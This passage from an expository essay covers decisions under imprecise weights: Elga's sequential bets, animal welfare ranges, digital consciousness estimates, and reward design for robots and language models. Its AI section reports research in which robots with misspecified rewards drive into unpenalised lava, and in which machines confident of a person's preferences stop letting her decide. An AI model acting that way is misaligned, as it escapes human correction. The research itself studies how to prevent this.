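To apply this to weights, suppose someone receives two offers in turn. Offer 1 would give her 8 unfamiliar units and take away 3 familiar ones, like switching from A to B. Offer 2 would give her 4 familiar units and take away 8 unfamiliar ones. She knows about both offers from the start, and her view of w will not change between them.

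| Plan | Change in (familiar, unfamiliar) units | Value if w is 0.1 | Value if w is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Take only offer 1 | (−3, 8) | −2.2 | 5 |
| Take only offer 2 | (4, −8) | 3.2 | −4 |
| Refuse both | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Offer 1 is worth taking if w is above 0.375, and offer 2 if w is below 0.5. Under maximality she may refuse each of them, but if she refuses both, she misses the gain of 1 familiar unit she would have made by taking both, whatever w is. Someone with a single weight wouldn't refuse both, because every weight is above 0.375 or below 0.5.

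Elga concludes that perfectly rational people have single credences. This does not imply that only one credence is rational, and his argument does not favour equal weights over others. With a flat prior, the person takes only offer 1, because the mean of w is 0.55. With a weight of 0.2, she would take only offer 2, which would meet Elga's requirement just as well. Ignoring the unfamiliar dimension would also meet it. She would again take only offer 2, although this leaves her 4 units worse off if w is 1.

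Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both offers. He thought she need not use the same probabilities in both choices, and that requiring this would make her judgements too rigid over time. Elga admits he has no further argument against this view, and simply asks readers to imagine someone who refuses both. He judges that she has done something wrong. This is plausible if she knew about both offers in advance, but much less clear if the second came as a surprise.

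One could instead require her to evaluate the offers by the midpoint of her range, but Elga objects that this gives her exact betting odds, which are no easier to justify than exact credences. She could also narrow her set of weights whenever she acts. If she refuses offer 1, she drops all weights above 0.375, and then she has to take offer 2. Elga objects that choosing a raincoat over a suede jacket should not make anyone more confident of rain. This objection is good if w has a definite value, since her choices give her no evidence about it. It is weaker if w is indeterminate, because she is then deciding how much the unfamiliar dimension will count for her, not forming a belief about a fact. But one arbitrary choice would then determine many later ones.

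The most natural reply applies maximality to whole plans. Taking both offers is better than refusing both on every weighting, so this rule excludes refusing both and permits the other three plans. The drawback is that her past choices now affect what she ought to do. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. Under this rule, she must take the second bet if she has refused the first, but may refuse it if nobody offered her the first, even though the second bet has the same consequences in both situations. If breaking a plan doesn't bother Sally, Elga sees no more reason for a rule against breaking plans than for a rule against breaking mirrors. Defenders of sticking to plans answer that people who do so end up better off by their own standards.

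In another reply, the person still makes each choice separately but looks ahead. Suppose she follows Γ-maximin, which selects the option with the best worst case. If she takes offer 1, she will also take offer 2, because both together guarantee a gain of 1, while offer 1 alone could leave her with a loss of 2.2. If she refuses offer 1, she will also refuse offer 2, because she could lose 4 by taking it. Taking offer 1 therefore leads to a gain of 1 and refusing it leads to 0, so she takes both offers. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012), Elga concedes that his argument does not refute this rule.

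But he points out that someone who follows it will sometimes pay to avoid information. With White's coin, for example, suppose a bet on heads wins $15 or loses $10. The bet is worth $2.50 to her before she sees which side landed up. Afterwards it could be worth anything from −$10 to $15, so she would refuse it. If she can bet only after the toss, she should pay up to $2.50 for a blindfold. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, also finds an acceptable rule for Elga's two bets, but then constructs a more elaborate sequence that is harder for defenders of sets to handle.

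Roberts, in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, avoids special rules for sequences by treating imprecise credences as vague ones. The rule is still to maximise expected value, but it can be indeterminate what that requires. On this view, someone who refuses both offers has definitely made a mistake, but it is indeterminate which refusal was the mistake. Only the first refusal was a mistake on weightings above 0.5, only the second was on weightings below 0.375, and both were on weightings in between. Having refused offer 1, she is not definitely required to take offer 2, because taking it would make things worse on weightings above 0.5. Her past choices therefore do not change what she ought to do now.

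This fits Broome's view that conflicts of value are cases of vagueness, and it explains what is wrong with refusing both offers, but it gives her little help in making either choice. Evaluating whole plans is more useful to someone who knows which offers are coming. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with sets of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices.

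### What counts as evidence about a weight

A person can use Bayes's rule only if she can say how likely the evidence would be on each hypothesis. This is easy when the hypotheses are about a coin, but hard when they are about a weight. Suppose a man who can no longer form new memories says that his diary is a comfort to him. His report is evidence about how he feels, but it is unclear how much more likely the report would be if w were 0.2 than if it were 0.8, because someone still has to decide how much such feelings count.

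When people think about values, they usually look for new cases and analogies, then adjust their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. Rawls called this state reflective equilibrium. For example, someone who thinks it hardly matters that the copied mind has only footage of its past may also think that the man with the diary is badly off. She can give the copy's condition more weight, decide that she was wrong about the man, or find a relevant difference between them. Each option would make her judgements fit together, but they lead to different values of w.

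Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, argues that a probabilistic account of seeking reflective equilibrium has to allow for awareness growth, which means becoming aware of claims one has never considered. Ordinary updating cannot handle this, because it starts from the probabilities a person has already assigned, and she has assigned none to a claim that never occurred to her. Rationality constrains awareness growth much less than it constrains ordinary updating, so Vallinder concludes that it places only weak constraints on people who seek reflective equilibrium.

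*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) describes two constraints on how a person's credences should change when she becomes aware of a new possibility. Richard Bradley proposes that the credences she already had should keep their ratios. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 that the copy's condition doesn't matter and 0.4 that it is bad. She then realises that it might be good, perhaps because the copy is free of painful memories. If she gives this new possibility a credence of 0.1, the old ones become 0.54 and 0.36. If she gives it 0.5, they become 0.3 and 0.2. Both changes keep the ratio at 3 to 2, so the rule does not determine how much credence to give the new possibility. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson propose that her current credences should match the average of those she expects to have after becoming aware of more. This rules out expecting to move in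 a particular direction, but it does not determine what her new credences should be.

The principle of indifference could supply the missing number. Suppose someone with a flat prior from 0.1 to 1 realises that w could be as low as −1, and spreads her credence evenly over the wider range. The new part of the range gets credence 0.55, the mean of w falls to 0, and she switches from B to A. Her choice now depends on how she happens to measure the new possibilities, as it did with the old ones. Someone with a set of weightings adds the new ones to it, which leaves A and B unranked. Suspending judgement about how much the unfamiliar dimension matters requires the least revision, because it never depended on a list of possible answers.

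### Refining the options

London and Mohseni study the discovery that an option may have better and worse versions. People can use this discovery without first settling the weights. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange. They seem to be in direct conflict until they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. "Divide the orange" covers several different divisions, and one of them gives both people what they most want.

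In the model, a person splits an option A\* into two versions that she had not distinguished. She will value them at u₁ and u₂, and q is the probability of the first version if she chooses A\* without specifying which. She doesn't yet know these numbers, but her current valuation of A\* has to equal the average she expects:

U(A\*) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

So she does not expect the option as a whole to turn out better or worse than she thought. She must also think it possible that the two versions differ in value. The theorem then states that refining her best option has a strictly positive expected value, provided it costs nothing:

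E[max(u₁, u₂)] > U(A\*)

The proof is that the better of two unequal things is always worth more than their average. For example, suppose an option is worth 10. The person thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it consists of two equally likely versions worth 12 and 8, and a 0.5 chance that both are worth 10. If she looks more closely, she will end up with 12 or 10, so she can expect 11. If each further refinement takes time or effort and brings a smaller expected gain than the one before, she should continue until the gain is no longer worth it.

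She gains because she can choose the better version, so the theorem does not apply to distinctions she can't act on. It also assumes she can put a single value on each option, which someone with a set of weightings cannot do. London and Mohseni therefore prove a second result for people who don't know how to weigh their values against each other. Refinement may reveal a version that is at least as good as every alternative on each dimension and better on at least one. She can then choose it without any weights.

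In the running example, B (7, 8) might turn out to be the average of two equally likely versions, (10.5, 9) and (3.5, 7). The first is better than A (10, 0) on both dimensions, so it beats A at any positive weight. If the versions are instead (8, 12) and (6, 4), the better one beats A only if w is above 1/6, so it and A are still unranked, although A is now better on a smaller part of the range.

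The second result shows only that such a discovery is possible, with some chance of happening, and it assumes that the person's expectations already allow for this. So she has a reason to look for better versions but no assurance of finding one. She also has to know which direction counts as better on each dimension. If w could be as low as −0.1, the version (10.5, 9) might be worth only 9.6, less than A. Someone who doesn't know whether an unfamiliar experience is good or bad would do better to look for a version like (10.2, 0), which has more familiar units than A and the same number of unfamiliar ones.

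## How much the experiences of unlike minds count

Donors already face a choice much like the one between options A and B. They can pay to protect children from malaria or to get hens out of cages, and few of them have any intuition about how much a hen's suffering counts relative to a person's. Researchers at the think tank Rethink Priorities tried to quantify such comparisons between 2021 and 2023.

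The researchers started with the welfare range, which is the difference between the best and worst welfare an animal can have at any one time. If a human's welfare can run from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −5 to 5, the hen's range is 0.1 of a human's. An animal's weight, w, is its welfare range divided by a human's. To use this ratio as a weight, they assumed that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experiences (hedonism) and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

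Welfare ranges concern the intensity of welfare at a moment, not over a lifetime, so a weight of 1/3 for hens would not mean that three hens are worth one person. An animal with a range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity for welfare of a human who lives for 80.

### From traits to a number

Nobody can directly measure how intense a hen's pain is, so the researchers began with theories about what feelings are for. Feelings may signal what is good or bad for an animal, let it compare options on a common scale, or help it learn. If so, animals with richer emotions or more complex ways of making decisions might also feel more intensely. *The Welfare Range Table* covers more than 90 traits that could be evidence of this in 11 farmed species. The evidence has many gaps and rarely shows that an animal lacks a trait.

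Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains how the team turned these findings into estimates. Reviewers judged how likely each animal was to have each trait. "Likely yes", for example, became a probability between 0.75 and 1, with every value equally likely, and "unknown" became 0. In each of 10,000 simulations, a program used these probabilities to decide at random which traits the animal had. It added up the traits, counting five times those the team was most confident about, and compared the total with that of a human who has every trait. It then allowed for the possibility that some animals have more experience per second than humans, and multiplied the result by the probability that the animal is sentient, meaning that it has feelings at all.

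The models differ in how they use the totals. One approach compares them directly, another cubes them first, and a third divides the total for traits related to feeling by the total for traits related to thinking. An animal with half of a human's total gets a welfare range of 0.5 by the first method and 0.125 by the second. The third method can give an animal with a simple mind a larger range than a human.

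Duffy gave the models equal weight when combining their results. The eight models that used the table of traits each got a probability of 1/8. In a second calculation, Duffy added a ninth model, in which an animal's welfare range is its number of neurons divided by a human's, and gave each model a probability of 1/9. The starting probabilities of sentience were also an equal mixture of earlier estimates by three researchers. Duffy admits that an exponent of 1/4 in the sentience formula could just as well have been 1/2 or 1/6.

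These are the results for nine of the species, with neuron counts included:

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.512 | 1.031 | 0.484 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.327 | 0.856 | 0.326 |
| Octopuses | 0.004 | 0.238 | 1.527 | 0.349 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.087 | 0.590 | 0.175 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.449 | 0.148 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.055 | 0.495 | 0.136 |
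| Shrimp | 0 | 0.029 | 1.095 | 0.190 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.014 | 0.215 | 0.044 |
| Silkworms | 0 | 0.001 | 0.068 | 0.018 |

Rethink Priorities published slightly different medians, such as 0.332 for chickens, and calls its estimates placeholders. The researchers find it implausible that bees have a larger welfare range than salmon, but they left the result alone because they knew of no non-arbitrary way to adjust it. They also doubt that anyone's intuitions about animals' capacity for welfare deserve much trust. Their own view is less exact than the table. Assuming hedonism and sentience, they are 65% confident that the welfare ranges of humans and the farmed vertebrates are within a factor of ten of each other.

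In 2024 the project became a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, edited by the philosopher Bob Fischer, which describes its results as tentative. Fischer writes in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method is unchanged, and that the main finding is still that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than human ones. But the book replaces equal weights with a credence of 0.6 in a model that adds up traits, 0.3 in one based on the nervous system, and 0.1 in one that gives every species the same range. Its mean for chickens is 0.40, and its estimates for carp and shrimp rose more than its estimate for chickens. Critics complain that the book hardly explains the new weights.

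### People or hens

Suppose a donor can give $1,000 either to a global health charity or to a campaign for cage-free hens. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving has spent a little over $1 billion on charities recommended by GiveWell. According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), this money has saved more than 100,000 lives, at about $10,000 each. If each life saved means 50 more years in good health, a healthy year costs $200, and the donor's $1,000 buys five.

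In an illustration from Rethink Priorities, a caged hen is half as badly off as a hen can be, and a cage-free hen is a quarter as badly off as a hen can be. A year without the cage is then worth 0.25 × w healthy human years. The illustration doesn't include a cost, but if we assume the campaign can free one hen for one year for $1, the donor's $1,000 is worth 250w healthy years. That is more than five if w is above 0.02.

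The three approaches give three different answers:

- Using the mean of 0.326, the campaign is worth 81.5 healthy years, so it easily beats the charity.
- Using the whole interval from 0.002 to 0.856 as a set, the campaign is worth anything from 0.5 to 214 healthy years, so the two are unranked.
- If the donor sets hens aside, the campaign is worth nothing to her, so she gives to the charity.

These answers depend on the cost of freeing a hen. At $200 per healthy year, a hen's year without a cage is worth $50 × w, so the donor can work out where each answer changes:

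| Cost per hen per year | Mean | Set | Setting hens aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $0.10 | Campaign | Campaign | Charity |
| $0.10 to $16.30 | Campaign | Unranked | Charity |
| $16.30 to $42.80 | Charity | Unranked | Charity |
| Over $42.80 | Charity | Charity | Charity |

In a choice between helping hens and helping people, all three approaches agree only if freeing a hen costs more than $42.80 a year, and then they favour people. They also agree about choices that don't affect hens, such as one between two health charities. If two hen campaigns have the same budget, the mean and the set both favour the one that frees more hens, but a donor who sets hens aside has no reason to prefer either.

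The calculation assumes that welfare ranges are symmetrical around zero. If a hen's range ran from −9 to 1 instead of −5 to 5, the improvement would be worth 0.45w instead of 0.25w, and all the dollar limits in the table would rise by 80%. Rethink Priorities gives an example in which the human range also changes, running from 0 to 100, and puts the benefit at 0.225 healthy years per hen, but a quarter of 9 is 2.25, and 2.25 divided by 100 is 0.0225.

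The first row of the table is also less secure than it looks. Duffy multiplied welfare ranges by a probability of sentience, which averages 0.876 for chickens. But if hens have no feelings, the true value of w is 0, not some small positive number. If the set of weights includes 0, the campaign can't beat the charity on every weighting, however cheap it is. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* for its current fund, which divides money between causes, separates the probability that an animal is sentient from the weight given to its experiences. It treats a 50% chance that a chicken feels pain as a gamble, unlike a certain weight of 0.5, so that donors who dislike risk can treat the two differently.

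### What the average conceals

The interval for chickens starts at 0.002 because of the neuron-count model. Without that model, it runs from 0.086 to 0.892, and the campaign at $1 per hen is worth at least 21.5 healthy years, which is more than the charity at every point in the interval. The mean only rises from 0.326 to 0.368. Removing the model therefore hardly matters to a donor who uses the mean, but it lets a donor who uses the set rank the two options.

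This supports the complaint that the spread of results reflects the choice of models more than evidence about animals. Counting a hen's neurons more accurately would not reconcile the results of 0.002 and 0.368, because the disagreement is about whether neurons are the right thing to count. The mean of 0.326 hides this disagreement. The mean also uses the human range as the fixed unit. If the hen's range were the unit, the neuron-count model alone would raise the average for the human range to at least 45 times the hen's, which is the two-envelopes problem again.

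The equal weights also depend on how one counts the models. Eight of them use the same table of traits, so one could treat those eight as a single approach and neuron counts as another. If each approach got half the weight, the mean for chickens would fall to about 0.185. At $1 per hen, the campaign would still win easily, and would lose only if the neuron-count model had more than 95% of the weight. At $10 per hen, it would lose if that model had more than about 46%. The case for helping hens therefore depends on the exact weights only if the campaign is fairly expensive.

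The mean estimate of the welfare range of shrimp is more than six times the median, because some of the models allow very large ranges. A donor who uses the mean will therefore value a campaign for shrimp more than six times as highly as a donor who uses the median, though both have the same evidence.

Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, calls the project the most comprehensive attempt so far to compare welfare between species, but thinks many people trust its results too much. He points out that a species may score low because few scientists have studied it. The models also treat traits as either present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos can both count as "social", although bonobos probably have much more complex social lives. Adding thousands of narrower traits might widen the gap between simple and complex animals. It is also unclear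 whether some traits should count at all, since anxiety, for example, might add to an animal's worst experiences or just crowd out other feelings.

Fischer accepts these limitations but replies that they don't all bias the estimates in the same direction. Correcting for the lack of research would raise the estimates for animals such as fish and flies, while measuring traits by degree would lower some estimates. He doesn't know what the net effect would be, and says the exact numbers are almost certainly wrong. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the estimates are obviously too high, but it doesn't justify using 0.326 for chickens rather than, say, 0.1. At a cost of $10 per hen, that difference would change the donor's choice.

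Rejecting hedonism could also change the results. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* contrasts hedonism with theories on which knowledge, friendship and meaningful work are good in themselves. Humans can have more of some of these goods than hens can. Rethink Priorities argues that pleasure and pain matter a great deal even on such theories, so rejecting hedonism might reduce the estimates by about two thirds, but not much more. The campaign at $1 per hen would then be worth about 27 healthy years at the mean, still well above five. Someone who thinks the other goods make human welfare a hundred times as important would disagree, and counting traits could not show that she was wrong.

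Defenders of the project also reply that people who refuse to estimate still make comparisons. Rethink Priorities' *How to measure capacity for welfare and moral status* observes that donors who choose to help one species rather than another are often implicitly judging how much the two are worth. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* adds that without explicit comparisons, habit and whatever seems most shocking tend to decide the matter, and nobody examines the result.

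A donor who gives to the health charity when freeing a hen costs $1 is choosing as if w were below 0.02, even if she doesn't believe it is. The hens stay caged whatever she believes, so the defenders are right that refusing to estimate has consequences. That doesn't show that a poor estimate is better than none, and estimates also rely on default assumptions, such as counting every unknown trait as absent.

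Rethink Priorities' current model includes versions of more than one response. Users divide their credence among worldviews, which can assign different weights to animals. Each worldview also has a "cluelessness factor" for each future period, and setting it to 0 leaves out effects in that period that might be good or bad. The model then combines the worldviews by six methods and takes a weighted average of the results. This makes the assumptions easier to see and vary. But users need credences for the methods as well as the worldviews, and Rethink Priorities says there is no clear way to set them.

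### Digital minds

The comparison is harder still for digital minds, because it is less clear that they have any experiences. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) uses 13 views about what makes a system conscious, ranging from scientific theories to the idea that anything that seems like a person is conscious. The researchers break these views down into 206 indicators, such as whether a system has a model of itself, and ask experts how likely each system is to have each indicator. They then average the results from the 13 views, both with equal weights and with weights based on how plausible a small group of experts found each view.

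The evidence is against the large language models of 2024 being conscious, but it is not decisive, and some of the 13 views favour the conclusion that they are. The evidence against consciousness is much stronger for ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, while the model strongly favours consciousness in chickens. But the final probabilities depend on a starting probability of 1/6, which is largely arbitrary. Shiller and colleagues advise particular caution about the probabilities and call even comparisons between systems tentative.

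Knowing that an AI system was conscious would not reveal its welfare range. When someone asked whether the method for animals could be extended to AI systems, Fischer replied that the problem is basically intractable for now if hedonism is true. People have no reason to think any state of an AI system is the same type of state as a feeling in an animal. The traits in the table are evidence about hens only if hens' feelings do roughly what human feelings do, and people have no basis for assuming the same of a machine. Fischer thinks other theories of welfare might make the question easier.

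*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to forecast the total welfare capacity of digital minds. The question presupposed that human and digital welfare can be at least roughly compared, and it covered only digital minds with at least roughly human welfare capacity. The forecasts therefore exclude systems with some experience but smaller welfare ranges, though one participant expected many such systems to come first.

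## Machines that meet features their designers never considered

Machines also make choices that affect things nobody has given a weight. Designers often tell a machine what to aim for with a reward function, which gives a number to each thing the machine could do. The simplest kind is a weighted sum of features, such as how long a robot takes to reach its target and how much grass it drives over:

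r(a) = w₁φ₁(a) + w₂φ₂(a) + … + wₙφₙ(a)

The value of a course of action a is the sum V(a) = Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(a), where φᵢ(a) is the amount of feature i that a involves and wᵢ is that feature's weight. This is the same sum as V(a) = f(a) + w·g(a), but with more dimensions. If the designers never thought of a feature, the sum has no term for it, and the machine chooses as if its weight were zero, although nobody decided that it should.

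### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She considers only grass and dirt when she writes its reward function. The robot later comes to lava, which the function does not penalise, and drives into it.

"Inverse Reward Design" proposes that the robot treat the reward function Alice wrote as evidence about the one she intended. A function that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour everywhere she tested the robot, so the robot should consider that function just as likely to be the one she intended as the one she wrote.

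To make this exact, let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, w\* the weights she intended and M̃ the training environment. The method assumes that designers tend to write weights that lead to good behaviour in training:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". φ̃ lists the average amount of each feature when the robot follows w̃ in training, so w\*·φ̃ is how good that behaviour really is. The number β is higher for more skilful designers. Bayes's rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the intended weights:

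P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) × exp(β w\*·φ̃) / Z(w\*)

Z(w\*) is the total of exp(β w\*·φ̃) over all the reward functions the designer could have written, and P(w\*) is the prior.

Suppose β is 1 and Alice could have written only two reward functions, which lead to different routes in training. Under one candidate for her intended weights, the route she chose is worth 3 and the other is worth 1, so the probability that she would write the function she did is e³/(e³ + e), or 0.88. Under another candidate the two values are swapped, and the probability is 0.12. Her choice therefore favours the first candidate by about 7 to 1. But neither route crosses lava, so these figures are the same whatever weight lava has. Unless the prior links lava's weight to the others, the robot's beliefs about lava do not change.

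The method identifies which weights the robot doesn't know, but the designers still have to supply a prior for them. Treating reward functions that behave alike as equally likely is a form of the principle of indifference, and the results depend on how the designers describe the features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would come close to the true reward.

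"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The paper compared how often robots entered lava when they used the method and when they took the written reward literally.

In the easier tests, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. In the harder ones, it instead received 50 numbers from each cell of the map, which varied with the terrain. The designer intended a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and fitted a function to 1,000 examples of these familiar terrains.

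Robots using the method avoided lava reliably in the easier tests. They did about as well in the harder tests when the designer fitted the reward directly to the 50 numbers. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into target, dirt or grass, partly because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

In another test, two sensors classified every cell the same way in training, but one then classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. A literal robot might head for the lava, while a robot using the method went to the target that both sensors identified.

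### Why uncertainty alone changes nothing

As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain, a robot that maximises expected reward uses only the mean of each weight, since E[w·φ] = E[w]·φ. Uncertainty about lava, which is the spread around that mean, therefore affects the robot's choice only if it is averse to risk. For this reason, they had their Lavaland robots choose the route with the best reward under the least favourable of a sample of weights, which is Γ-maximin applied to weights.

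Suppose a robot can go round a patch of strange ground, which brings (10, 0), or cross it, which brings (12, 4). Its designers have no idea whether the ground is good or bad, so they allow any w from −1 to 1.

| Response | Value of crossing | Value of going round | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat prior, expected value | 12 | 10 | Cross |
| Setting the unfamiliar dimension aside | 12 | 10 | Cross |
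| Set of weightings, maximality | 8 to 16 | 10 | Either |
| Set of weightings, Γ-maximin | 8 | 10 | Go round |

With either of the first two responses, the robot behaves as Alice's original robot did, though with the flat prior this happens only because the range is symmetrical. If w could be anything from −10 to 1, a flat prior would make crossing worth −6, and the robot would go round. But designers who choose that range have already decided that unfamiliar things are more likely to be very bad than very good.

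One problem with choosing by the worst case is that the result depends on the zero point as well as the unit. In the running example, A won by 10 to 7.8. If the robot instead measures every option as a gain or loss relative to B, then B scores 0 and A scores between −5 and 2.2, so B wins. In general, the reference option wins unless another option is better at every weight.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. With the starting state as the reference, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Using the average behaviour in training as the reference worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. The researchers expect the right reference point to depend on the situation, so designers who can't foresee the situation have little guidance in choosing one.

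### What caution costs

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to infer rewards from an expert's behaviour instead of using a written reward function. It illustrates the effect of caution with a small grid whose goal is in the top right corner. The robot knows the reward of every tile except the one in the middle of the right-hand edge. Its prior for that tile has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It sees one demonstration, which leaves open whether the tile is worth crossing.

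From the bottom right corner, the robot can go straight up through the unknown tile or go left around it. If it uses its mean estimate of each reward, going up is worth 8.0 and going left 5.2, so it goes through the tile. If it subtracts two standard deviations from each estimate, going up is worth 2.7, so it goes around.

Nothing in the demonstration supports subtracting two standard deviations rather than one or three. Subtracting two lowers the value of going up by 5.3, but slightly more than one would be enough to make the robot switch routes. The robot discounts rewards by 20% per step, so it would also go round if its mean estimate for the tile were about 3.5 lower, even with nothing subtracted.

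Bajgar and colleagues also measured how much caution lowered robots' scores in 100 random grids of 64 tiles. Each robot saw five demonstrations of at most five steps, so it had no direct evidence about most of the tiles. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the best possible, robots that maximised expected reward scored 70.8 on average, while the cautious robots, which maximised their average result in the worst 10% of cases, scored 66.9.

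The cautious robots did little better in the worst cases. A slower but more accurate method of inference put their average in the worst 10% of cases at 49.7, against 49.0 for the others, a difference well within the margin of error. When the robots used the slower method themselves, the cautious ones scored 75.8 and the others 75.4, and caution raised the worst-case average from 59.9 to 62.1. Some of the cautious robots' disadvantage therefore seems to come from estimating the worst cases badly, not from caution itself.

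Even so, a cautious robot will pass up good opportunities. The best possible behaviour in these grids scored −4.1 in the worst 10% of cases, because it did not avoid tiles with very uncertain rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

The more unfamiliar features an action changes, the larger the gain a cautious robot needs before it will act. Suppose an action changes n unfamiliar features by one unit each, and each weight has its own flat prior from −1 to 1. A robot that compares the worst case with doing nothing will act only if the action gains more than n units on familiar features. If the weights are independent, a robot that subtracts two standard deviations from the expected value needs a gain of 2√(n/3).

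| Unfamiliar features | Gain needed: worst case | Gain needed: two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 11.5 |

In a new environment, nearly every action changes something unfamiliar, so a robot that judges actions only by their worst possible outcome would do almost nothing. Doing nothing is not always safe, since a rescue robot that stands still may let people die.

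### Asking people who cannot compare the options

The robot could ask its designers instead, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest. With the flat prior from −1 to 1, there is a 0.25 chance that w is below −0.5. If it is, a correct answer would stop the robot from crossing the strange ground and save it 1 familiar unit on average, so an answer that is sure to be right is worth 0.25 familiar units. If the person answering is wrong more than 10% of the time, the robot does better by crossing without asking.

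Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove more general results of this kind in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In their model, a robot can carry out a new plan, keep to the existing one or let a person decide. Its only objective is to satisfy her preferences, which it has to learn from her earlier choices.

If a person never makes mistakes and a robot is uncertain what she wants, letting her decide is always at least as good as the alternatives. If she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain what she wants, it never lets her decide. In 1,000 simulations, the robot learned from 30 choices that included some mistakes. Robots that kept only one best estimate of her preferences never let her decide.

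But the person may have no answer to give, especially in the situations Armstrong calls morally underdefined. Companies often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and usually don't let those people say they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues argue that this makes rational people look irrational.

In their model, the person has two utility functions and no fixed way to combine them. When she has to choose, she adds them up with whatever weights come to mind, and these vary from one occasion to the next. Let u₁(x) and u₂(x) be the values of option x on the two functions, and let t be the average weight of u₁, so that 1 − t is the average weight of u₂. The probability that she chooses x over y is approximately:

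Φ( [t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / (τ|d₁ − d₂|) )

Here d₁ = u₁(x) − u₁(y), d₂ = u₂(x) − u₂(y), τ measures how much her weights vary, and Φ turns the result into a probability.

Suppose she chooses between A (10, 0) and B (7, 8), her weight on familiar units averages 0.7, and τ is 0.1. Then d₁ is 3 and d₂ is −8, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.39 that she chooses A. If the options are instead (10, 8) and (7, 0), both differences favour the first, and she picks it almost every time.

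A machine that assumes a person has a single utility function will treat her changes of mind about two options as mistakes. If it is also certain of its estimate of her preferences, it will stop letting her decide. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people should be able to say that two options are incomparable, and that machines should learn incomplete preferences. In their model, this restores the result that no alternative is better than letting a rational person decide.

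In a simulation, a machine learned the preferences of a person with two hidden utility functions. The simulated person made 100 choices among 60 options, and could select several when none was better on both functions. The machine recovered both functions, up to changes of scale that keep the options in the same order.

Some critics say that machines should learn with sets of probabilities when they have too little information for precise ones. Benavoli and colleagues reply that a learner can use ordinary probabilities to learn imprecise preferences. This is a good reply because a learner with a suitable single prior over pairs of utility functions avoids belief inertia.

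But the learner finds out only how each function orders the options, not how far apart they are, so it can detect that A and B conflict but can't estimate how bad a wrong choice would be. In their model, a robot facing incomparable actions remains undecided and does nothing, so it needs another rule if it has to act. They also assume that the person keeps the existing plan unless the new one is better, which favours whatever is already in place.

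### Reward models with bounds

A more common way to allow for uncertainty is to keep a single scale and add a margin of error. Developers of language models train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models that give each answer a score with a lower and an upper bound. The paper counts a prediction as confident only if the ranges between the two answers' bounds do not overlap.

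For example, suppose one answer scores 1, with bounds of 0.5 and 1.5, and another scores 0, with bounds of −0.7 and 0.7. From the scores alone, the standard formula gives a probability of 0.73 that people prefer the first answer. With the bounds, the probability could be anything from 0.45 to 0.90. The prediction is not confident because the intervals overlap.

This test is the same as interval dominance, so it can fail to rank two answers that share an unfamiliar feature, even if one is better whatever the feature's weight.

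*RewardUQ* tests four methods, and none is best in every setting. The size and earlier training of the underlying language model matter most. Methods that leave this model unchanged do much better if it has already learned to predict preferences. The study does not test whether the bounds improve the training of language models.

The bounds are meant to represent uncertainty from too little data. Several of the methods estimate this uncertainty from how much different versions of a reward model disagree, but those versions won't necessarily disagree about a feature that was missing from all the training data. If people have no settled weight for the feature, more data may not help, because it could produce a narrow interval around an average of inconsistent choices.

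### Credences that change with the context

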